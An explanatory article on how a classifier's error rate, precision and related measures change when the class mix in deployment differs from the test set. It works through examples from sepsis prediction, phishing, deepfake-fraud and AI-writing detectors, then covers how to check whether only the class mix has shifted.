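# Predicting a Classifier's Error Rate When the Class Mix in Deployment Differs from Training

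## What a change in class mix does to an error rate

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a web page "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Its error rate is the share of cases it assigns to the wrong class. Developers measure this rate on development data, the labelled cases they use to train, tune and test the classifier before deployment. Users care about the error rate on the deployment population, the cases it classifies in use, most of which have no known label.

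One common reason the two rates differ is the class mix, meaning the proportions in which the classes occur in a population. With two classes, the mix can be described by the prevalence, which is the share of cases that are truly positive ("positive" being the class one is looking for). A test set may be half positive, while only one case in fifty is positive in use. The error rate from the test set then no longer applies, even if the classifier handles each class as well as before. If nothing else has changed, simple arithmetic gives the new rate. The error rate can fall even as most of the classifier's positive predictions become wrong.

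### The confusion matrix

Suppose the developers of a classifier test it on 200 positive and 200 negative cases. The classifier flags 180 of the positives, as it should, and 10 of the negatives, as it should not. A confusion matrix sets these decisions against the truth:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 190 |
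| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 190 (true negatives) | 210 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Thirty of the 400 decisions are wrong, which makes an error rate of 7.5% and an accuracy of 92.5%. The other common measures of yes-or-no decisions come from the same four cells:

- Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags: 180/200, or 90%.
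- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged: 190/200, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 180/190, or 94.7%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative: 190/210, or 90.5%.
- The flag rate is the share of all cases that the classifier flags: 190/400, or 47.5%. Anyone can observe it without labels.
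- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.85. A rule that flags at random has a J of zero, because it flags the same share of positives as of negatives.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish sensitivity and specificity from PPV and NPV by what each takes as given. Sensitivity and specificity start from the true class, which nobody knows when the decision is made. PPV and NPV start from the decision, so they bear directly on what a doctor needs to know about a flagged patient. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours, a sensitivity of 95%. It also flagged 164 benign ones, so a flagged woman had a 72% chance of malignancy. That 72% depends on the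 proportion of tumours in the dataset that were malignant, which was 49%.

### Why the class mixes differ

Labels are expensive and positives are often rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a developer who samples at random has to label about 10,000 cases to find 200 positives. Developers therefore usually collect positives separately, which makes them far more common in the data than in the world.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describe this practice in medical imaging. They organised RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous growth in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Even their hidden test set, which they meant to resemble routine surveillance, had 3,232 positive images out of 26,408, about 12%. They had to resample it to reach the ratio they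 expected in practice, one positive to 100 negatives.

Security researchers have the same habit. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) studied detectors of phishing sites, web pages that imitate trusted ones to steal passwords. They found that researchers had tested three earlier detectors on sets that were half phishing. The raw *PhreshPhish* test set was 46% phishing. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues judged that phishing is much rarer in real use, and built benchmark sets with five phishing rates from 0.05% to 5%.

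A balanced test set is useful because, for a fixed number of labelled cases, it measures the classifier's performance on positives and negatives about equally well. A random sample of 400 cases at 2% prevalence would contain only about eight positives. However, the overall error rate on the balanced set is misleading when quoted as the error rate for a population with a different class mix.

Other differences in class mix come from circumstance. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) lists sample selection, season and geography among the common causes. Referral also changes the mix, because a specialist clinic sees patients whom another doctor already suspects of having a disease, so disease is more common there than in the practice that sent them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020)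 also names the inclusion criteria of studies, which determine who enters the development data.

Collecting a second dataset may not fix this. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that independent studies can share a recruitment bias. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them.

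### Label shift and covariate shift

Whether old measurements are of any use in a new population depends on what exactly has changed. Write X for the features of a case (the pixels of an image, say) and Y for its class, with P for probabilities in the development data and Q for probabilities in deployment. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the standard definitions of two idealised kinds of change:

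- Label shift: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). The class mix changes, and the cases within each class keep the same distribution of features.
- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). Different cases occur, and the probability of each class, given the features, stays the same.

Castro and colleagues illustrate label shift with skin lesions labelled by biopsy. The disease causes the lesion's appearance, so if melanoma is rarer in one region than in another, one can reasonably expect melanomas to look much the same in both. Dockès and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with an imagined study that discards noisy scans, which changes the collection of images but not what a given image implies about the tumour.

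Under label shift, by contrast, the probability of each class given an image does change. An ambiguous lesion is less likely to be melanoma where melanoma is rare, even if it looks identical to one from elsewhere.

Label shift does not change the classifier's behaviour within each class. The classifier decides whether to flag a case from its features alone, so sensitivity is the share of positives whose features trigger a flag. If the distribution of features among positives stays the same, so does that share. The same reasoning applies to specificity, and Moreo states the result for any fixed function of the features. The 90% and 95% in the example therefore still hold in a population with a different class mix, as long as label shift describes the change well. Sometimes it does not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for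 practical purposes but acknowledges that study design and population factors can change them.

### The error rate as a weighted average

A wrong decision is either a missed positive or a false alarm. Missed positives make up prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Adding them gives

error rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

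On the balanced test set, the error rate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 7.5%, which matches the counted rate. In deployment at 2% prevalence, it becomes 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.1%. Out of 10,000 cases, 200 are positive, and the classifier misses 20 of them. The other 9,800 are negative, and it wrongly flags 490 of those, for a total of 510 errors.

So the error rate has improved by almost a third, and the classifier is no better than it was. A rearrangement makes the reason plain:

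error rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (specificity − sensitivity)

The error rate is a linear function of prevalence. In the example, the slope is 0.05. It is positive because the classifier errs less often on negatives than on positives, so the error rate falls in deployment, where negatives are more common. If sensitivity were higher than specificity, the same fall in prevalence would have raised the error rate. If the two were equal, the error rate would have stayed the same however far the class mix shifted, so a stable error rate is no evidence of a stable class mix.

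The formula extends to any number of classes. The error rate is the sum, over all classes, of each class's frequency times the share of its cases that the classifier gets wrong. Godau and colleagues recommend a more general version, the expected cost, which gives each kind of confusion its own weight. If all the weights are equal, it reduces to the ordinary error rate.

A rule that never flags anything would have a lower error rate than the classifier. It would miss all 200 positives in 10,000 cases but make no other mistakes, so its error rate would be 2%. Van Calster and colleagues note that the stronger the imbalance, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy in this way. For example, one of the RARE25 teams reached an accuracy of 97.25% on its own validation images while finding about two thirds of the cancerous growths. About 5% of the images in its data were positive, so a rule that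 never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 95%.

### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm follows from the same ingredients. Among all cases, the true flags make up prevalence × sensitivity and the false flags (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Hence

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The denominator is the flag rate, the share of all cases that the classifier flags. At a prevalence of 2%, it is 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067, so the PPV is 0.018/0.067, or about 27%, compared with about 95% on the test set. Out of 10,000 cases, the classifier flags 670, of which 180 are positive and 490 are negative.

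Before a case is classified, the odds that it is positive are prevalence / (1 − prevalence). A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which in the example is 0.90/0.05 = 18. On the test set the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1. In deployment they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 18 to 49. The flag is equally strong evidence in both settings, but the odds start much lower in deployment.

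The share of flags that are true also determines whether the classifier has a lower error rate than a rule that never flags. Compared with that rule, the classifier makes one fewer error for every true flag and one more for every false flag, so its error rate is lower only when more than half of its flags are true. In the example, this requires a prevalence above 5.3%.

None of this is new mathematics, but there are few direct measurements of it, since the people who hold a pile of flagged cases seldom know which are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where they could look up the answer. Their detector scanned the price of stock index futures for sudden moves and took each as a sign of an economic announcement, and official calendars showed which announcements had really happened. They ran it on three pools of candidate dates:

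| Pool of dates | Prevalence of real announcements | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| The US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18% |

Someone who averaged the PPV from the two favourable pools would have expected 95.5% in the remaining one. The formula gives 17.7%, and the measured value was 18.3%. This agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the formula can forecast PPV, because Huang and colleagues used each pool's own prevalence and sensitivity and derived only the false positive rate separately. Their counts also imply that sensitivity was 90% on the central bank's calendar but only about two thirds on the business days, so the pools differed in more than class mix. The central bank's calendar contained no negatives, so the detector could not have raised a false alarm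 there, and its perfect PPV in that pool is not evidence of accuracy.

The RARE25 results allow a similar check. At a threshold that caught 90% of the growths, the best entry had a PPV of 32% on the full test set, which implies a false positive rate of about 27%. With that rate, the formula predicts a PPV of 3.3% at one positive per 100 negatives. Jaspers and colleagues measured 3.5% on their resampled sets. In the phishing benchmarks, also at 90% sensitivity, the best of four models had a precision of 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing, 54% when 1% were, and 9% when 0.05% were.

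A classifier with a low PPV can still be useful. The ordinary error rate treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad, but in many uses they are not. The 10% threshold for ADNEX, for example, reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each malignant tumour correctly sent for advanced surgery. By that standard, the example classifier, with 2.7 false alarms for each positive it finds, is well worth having and much better than the rule that never flags. People acting on the alarms still need to know that roughly three in four are false.

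A classifier therefore has more than one error rate. In deployment, the example classifier is wrong on 5.1% of all cases, 73% of the cases it flags and 0.2% of the cases it doesn't flag. It is wrong on 10% of positive cases and 5% of negative cases. All five figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one should state its denominator.

### Which measures move with the class mix

Before making a decision, most classifiers give each case a score, which is the probability they assign to a class. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Scores are calibrated for a particular population if they match the observed frequencies there, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in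 the validation data, but the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

Label shift does not change the AUC, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. But it does affect calibration. Scores calibrated on a balanced test set are too high when positives are rare in deployment, and they need a separate correction.

For measures based on decisions, the example gives these values:

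| Measure | Test set, 50% positive | Deployment, 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| PPV | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| NPV | 90.5% | 99.8% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it changes with the class mix because PPV does. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between decisions and true classes. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, stays fixed because it does not depend on how common each class is. The area under the precision-recall curve, which some researchers prefer to the AUC for rare classes, also changes with the class mix. For the best phishing model, it fell from 0.98 at the highest benchmark rate to 0.61 at the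 lowest.

Godau and colleagues measured how large these shifts are in practice. They trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks. They scored the networks first on class-balanced test sets, then on subsets in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest, a milder imbalance than the example's 49 to 1. Without adjustment, accuracy shifted by as much as 0.18, the Matthews coefficient by 0.32 and F1 by 0.46.

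Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn against reporting only measures that do not change with the class mix. Balanced accuracy can stay high while a classifier produces many false positives, as it does in the example, and they count the AUC among the measures with the same weakness. Van Calster and colleagues reply to critics of the AUC that it is not misleading, because it measures how well the scores separate the classes and nobody should expect it to measure anything else. The two positions are compatible, as the best RARE25 entry shows. It separated the classes well, with an AUC of 0.92, but at one positive per 100 negatives, about 96 of every 100 alarms at its high-sensitivity threshold were false.

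## Cases in which development figures misled operators

In the example, the class mix alone lowers the PPV from 95% to 27%. In a real deployment, a hospital may get too many false alarms because the condition is rare, because the classifier is weaker than its maker described, or for both reasons.

The odds form of the PPV formula separates these causes. The class mix affects only the starting odds, and the classifier's performance within each class affects only the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), by which a flag multiplies those odds. Sensitivity can be compared directly, because the class mix alone cannot make it lower in use than in the development data.

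### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

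In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (6.6%) of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the septic ones. These counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. The AUC was 0.63.

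The class mix explains none of the gap in AUC, since label shift doesn't affect the AUC. The PPV takes more work, because an AUC does not reveal the sensitivity at a particular threshold. A rough estimate is possible if one assumes that the scores of septic and non-septic patients follow two bell curves of equal width. At Michigan's false positive rate of 17%, the advertised AUC then corresponds to a sensitivity of 52% to 65%. (The same assumption turns the measured AUC of 0.63 into a sensitivity of 31%, close to the observed 33%.) This gives the following PPVs:

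| | Half of stays septic | 6.6% of stays septic |
|---|---|---|
| Model as advertised | 75–79% | 18–21% |
| Model as found at Michigan | 66% | 12% |

In terms of odds, the class mix accounts for a factor of 14 and the weaker model for a factor of 1.6 to 2. Even a model that performed as advertised would have been wrong in about four of every five alerts at Michigan. However, it would have missed 35% to 48% of the septic patients, while the actual model missed 67%, and none of that difference is due to the class mix.

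One likely cause is a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a study researcher's comment that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Another likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging the patients they are treating. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged at Michigan had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to review 38 flagged stays to find one of them.

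Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. But Michigan's result was not an outlier. The meta-analysis of three studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

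### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that each health system can fine-tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports its performance across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. This time the AUC, 0.82 to 0.92, was largely in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, but most alerts were still false. The table shows the results at the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60% in each system. The last column is the PPV that the same sensitivity and specificity would give on a test set in which half the cases had sepsis.

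| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUC | Specificity | PPV measured | PPV if half were septic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 78% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 83% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 91% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 94% |

The formula reproduces each measured PPV to within two percentage points, so the class mix accounts for nearly all of the difference between the last two columns. It also explains why a flag was less likely to be true at MetroHealth, where the model best distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. With Oregon's incidence, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been true.

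The class mix also depends on what counts as a case. The figures above count each hospital encounter once, but staff may receive an alert whenever a new score crosses the threshold, and most scores come when sepsis is not about to begin. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore also counted each score as a case, positive if sepsis began within four hours. By that count, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true one. The figure was 69 at Michigan, which implies that only about 0.2% of scores there came in the four hours before sepsis. A manager who expects a PPV of 13% may therefore find that only one alert in 69 is true even if the model has not become worse.

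Two other features of the study are unrelated to prevalence. First, the threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had a very different sensitivity. Second, the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour, who made up 30% of septic encounters at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

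Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, measured the sepsis prediction model's performance before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, sensitivity was 82%, the false positive rate was 19% and the positive predictive value (PPV) was 11%. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the PPV would have been 81% on a test set in which half the encounters were septic.

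The silent run also showed that prevalence can change without any change in the patients. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of encounters under Sepsis-3, a definition common in clinical research, but in only 1.2% under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting. The model had a higher AUC for the quality-reporting definition (0.94 against 0.89), but its PPV was only 6.8% because the rarity of the outcome outweighed the better separation.

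Hospitals have been slow to act on such results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. All four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues switched their alerts to the new model. The researchers advise others to validate it locally before switching. They also suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but left the PPV low in their simulation.

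### Phishing pages

In security, the misleading figures come mostly from test sets. The phishing benchmarks of Dalton and colleagues make it possible to isolate the effect of the class mix, because they drew the sets with different phishing rates from the same pool of pages. Their best model had a precision of 97.5% when 24% of the pages were phishing and the threshold caught 90% of them. This implies a false positive rate of 0.74%. If only the class mix changes, that rate should predict the precision at every other phishing rate:

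| Share of pages that are phishing | PPV predicted | PPV measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% | 55% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 9% |

The class mix accounts for the entire fall in precision. At the lowest phishing rates, measured precision is somewhat higher than predicted, probably because each of those benchmark sets contains very few phishing pages. The researchers averaged precision over hundreds of small sets, which tends to give a higher figure than calculating it for all the sets combined.

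The model would need a false positive rate of 0.045%, about a sixteenth of its actual rate, for half of its alarms to be correct when 0.05% of pages are phishing. Differences of this size are hard to see in precision measured on a test set with many phishing pages. At 24% phishing, the simplest of the four models had a precision of 90%, only a little below the best model's 97%. At 0.05%, their precision was 1.5% and 9%. A buyer who compared the two only at 24% would have had little reason to pay for the better one.

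These are benchmark results, so there is no operator's response to report. Dalton and colleagues found another source of inflated figures in older data. They had to remove over 65% of the pages labelled as phishing when they cleaned a public dataset of 60,000 pages. Many were error messages that had replaced the original page. A detector can learn to recognise an error message without learning anything about phishing, and its sensitivity would then be lower in use for a reason other than the class mix.

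### Scam calls and deepfakes

Fraudsters now use deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a real person) to impersonate executives and request money. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) calculated what a defence against such attacks would do in 100,000 interactions, most of them legitimate. The defence stops 90% of attacks in every row, and the second column gives the share of legitimate interactions it mistakenly interrupts.

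| Attacks | False alarm rate | Attacks stopped | Legitimate interactions interrupted | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The numbers are hypothetical, so the class mix explains all the differences between rows with the same false alarm rate. On a balanced test set, a defence with a 1% false alarm rate would have a PPV of 98.9%. The first and third rows have almost the same PPV because making attacks ten times rarer has nearly the same effect on the odds as raising the false alarm rate tenfold. A vendor would therefore have to cut the false alarm rate tenfold to make up for a tenfold drop in prevalence.

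In the second row, the defence handles 99.0% of interactions correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, even though doing nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Ho and colleagues want buyers to demand the base rate and test conditions behind any such claim.

Operators can also change the class mix themselves. If a company checks only requests for large transfers, attacks make up a larger share of what it checks. If this rule excludes nine tenths of the legitimate interactions and none of the attacks, the prevalence rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, and the same detector's PPV rises from 8.3% to nearly 48%. An extra check at that point may also take little effort. The target of one attempted fraud, in which someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, stopped it by asking a question that only the real executive could answer.

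The table assumes that the defence keeps stopping 90% of attacks, which is doubtful for a detector tested on old recordings. Ho and colleagues explain that many detectors look for traces such as flicker between frames or unnatural blinking. Newer generators leave fewer of these traces, and the compression in video calls can destroy the rest. They also separate detecting a deepfake from preventing the fraud, so a correct warning that arrives after the transfer doesn't count toward their 90%.

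### AI-writing detectors

Schools, publishers and employers use detectors to find text that a language model wrote. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and the same number of passages from each of four language models. At a score threshold of 0.5, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.11%, Pangram none and the open-source detector 95%.

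Short texts were harder to classify. On Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, GPTZero's false positive rate was 2.4% and Pangram's was 0.5%. Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds for each genre on the same passages they used to measure these rates. Pangram's threshold for Amazon reviews was only 0.008, so a user who kept it at 0.5 would see fewer false positives.

The research group Epoch AI later tested June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction.

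Nobody knows what share of the texts in a given classroom or inbox is AI-written, so the table gives the positive predictive value (PPV) for several shares. The first three rows use the average sensitivity over the four language models, and the last row uses the sensitivity for AI text from simple prompts.

| Detector and text | False positive rate | Sensitivity | PPV at 50% AI | PPV at 20% | PPV at 5% | PPV at 1% |
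|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, Amazon reviews | 0.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98% | 91% | 67% |
| GPTZero, all genres | 0.71% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 97% | 88% | 58% |
| GPTZero, Amazon reviews | 2.4% | 96.8% | 98% | 91% | 68% | 29% |
| Originality.ai, *Epoch AI* passages | 3.8% | 99.7% | 96% | 87% | 58% | 21% |

The decline within each row comes entirely from the class mix, which divides the odds that a flagged text is AI-written by 19 when 5% of texts are AI-written and by 99 when 1% are. The table omits Pangram's result across all genres because a false positive rate of zero gives a PPV of 100% at any class mix. But zero false positives out of 1,992 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, which would give a PPV of about 87% if 1% of texts were AI-written.

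Vendors' own false positive rates also have to be read alongside the share of papers that are AI-written. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% for Pangram's detector on academic essays and cites 0.51% for Turnitin, a competitor. Pangram calculates that a university receiving 100,000 papers a year would get 4 false flags from its detector and 500 from Turnitin's. If 1% of the papers were AI-written and Turnitin caught every one, about a third of its flags would be false. If 20% were AI-written, about 2% would be.

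Both high and low shares of AI text occur in practice. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023. If AI produced the entire increase, about half of the submissions were AI-written, and nearly all flags from a good detector would have been correct. Flags from the same detector would be much less reliable for a client who hires experienced writers and rarely receives AI text.

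Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, told NPR that she lost a job after a prospective client informed her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. The client confirmed the screening but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. Agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. If they respond to the same habits of style, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so one cannot simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

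Detectors also miss AI text, and prevalence does not explain this. In tests by Epoch AI, the three detectors missed at most two of 297 passages that came from a simple prompt. When the language model had five samples of an author's work to imitate, they missed between 10% and 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI passages in most categories after a program called StealthGPT had rewritten them. These misses barely lower the PPV. At a 5% share of AI text, lowering GPTZero's sensitivity from 98.6% to 89% reduces its PPV from 88% to 87%, so an editor who checks only how often its flags are correct would hardly notice that it was missing one AI text in nine.

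False positives can also rise for reasons other than the class mix. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a test in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students. At that rate, a flag is at most about twice as likely for an AI text as for one of these students' own essays, so it is weak evidence whatever the share of AI texts. Bloomberg also quotes Turnitin's false positive rate of 4% for single sentences. A student who writes 50 sentences without help would therefore have two flagged on average.

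OpenAI held back a detector of its own, partly out of concern for non-native writers. Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that he does not screen manuscripts with detectors, though he thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He would reject a suspicious submission without accusing its author.

McGraw now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, in the hope that her writing will look more human. If many writers do the same, human text will no longer resemble the older passages on which researchers measured the false positive rates. The specificity could then change even if the share of AI-written text stayed the same.

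## Checking that only the class mix has changed

So far, the predictions for the running example have used the test set's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% for deployment, which is valid under label shift. If the scanner, the patients or the meaning of the labels has also changed, correcting for the class mix can do harm. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that applying a label-shift correction to a covariate shift may drastically worsen calibration and clinical performance. The check therefore has to come before the correction, although with unlabelled data it can only rule out label shift, not prove it.

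### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know exactly the development distribution of features and classes, P(X, Y), and the deployment distribution of features, Q(X). We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment if and only if these distributions, together with an assumption about the kind of shift, leave only one possible Q(Y | X), the probability of each class given the features in deployment.

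One half of the proof is simple, because anyone who knows Q(Y | X) can calculate the error rate by averaging the probability of error over the deployment cases. For the other half, suppose that two different versions of Q(Y | X), A and B, both fit everything known. A classifier could flag the cases where A gives a lower probability of "positive" than B, and leave unflagged those where A gives a higher one. It would be wrong more often under A than under B on these cases, and equally often on the rest, where A and B agree. Its overall error rate is therefore higher under A, and nothing in the data shows whether A or B is true.

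A simplified version of the running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is only one feature, which each case either has or lacks, and the classifier flags the cases that have it. In the balanced development data, 90% of positives and 5% of negatives have the feature. In deployment, 6.7% of all cases have it.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | 90% of positives and 5% of negatives have the feature | 94.7% of cases with the feature and 9.5% of cases without it are positive |
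| Prevalence in deployment | 2% | 15.2% |
| Error rate | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| PPV | 27% | 95% |

Both columns fit the unlabelled data perfectly, because the 6.7% is the only figure we can observe. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of it.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that every classifier's error rate under covariate shift differs from its error rate under label shift. This is slightly too strong, and their derivation contains a sign error. In the table's example, a rule that never flags has a higher error rate under covariate shift than under label shift (15.2% against 2%), and the order reverses for a rule that always flags (84.8% against 98%). With a continuous feature, some threshold in between gives the same error rate under both. The general result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.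 So no method of predicting accuracy works for every kind of shift, and Garg and colleagues say this includes their own method, average thresholded confidence.

### The direction of cause and effect

The missing assumption has to come from knowing how the data arose. A common rule of thumb is that label shift is plausible when the class causes the features, and covariate shift when the features cause the class, because a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effects.

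*Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infectious disease, where the development data come from the start of an outbreak and the deployment data from after preventive measures. The measures make infection rarer, but they presumably do not change patients' symptoms. In contrast, *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) associates covariate shift with problems in which the features cause the outcome. For example, a lender may predict default from income and debts. If it opens a branch in a poorer district, more applicants will have low incomes, but an applicant with a given income and debts may be about as likely to default as before.

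Grading hip osteoarthritis from X-rays is a harder case. The disease damages the joint and so produces the image, which suggests label shift. But a radiologist grades the joint by looking at the image, so the image also produces the label, which suggests covariate shift. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a student thesis on this kind of grading, separates the true state of the joint from the label assigned to it. The rule gives an answer only after we decide which of these the classifier should predict. If it should predict the true state and the disease becomes rarer, label shift is the natural assumption. If it should predict the radiologist's grade and radiologists keep to the same standard, a given image receives the same grade everywhere, which is covariate shift.

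The rule can fail even when the direction is clear, so it only gives a hypothesis to test. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, point out that symptoms may depend on age as well as on disease. If the deployment population is older, the symptoms of its sick members will differ from those in the development data, even though the disease affects each person the same way as before.

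### Checking the flag rate

The simplest test uses only the flag rate. Under label shift,

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × Youden's J

Since prevalence lies between 0 and 1, the flag rate must lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity. In the running example, this range is 5% to 90%. A flag rate of 4% rules out label shift, because the classifier would flag 5% of cases even if none were positive. Solving the formula for prevalence would give −1.2%.

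This conclusion treats the specificity as exact, but the developers measured it on only 200 negatives. With so few, the gap between 4% and 5% is less than one standard error, so it is only a warning. With 5,000 development negatives and 10,000 deployment cases, the same gap would be nearly three standard errors.

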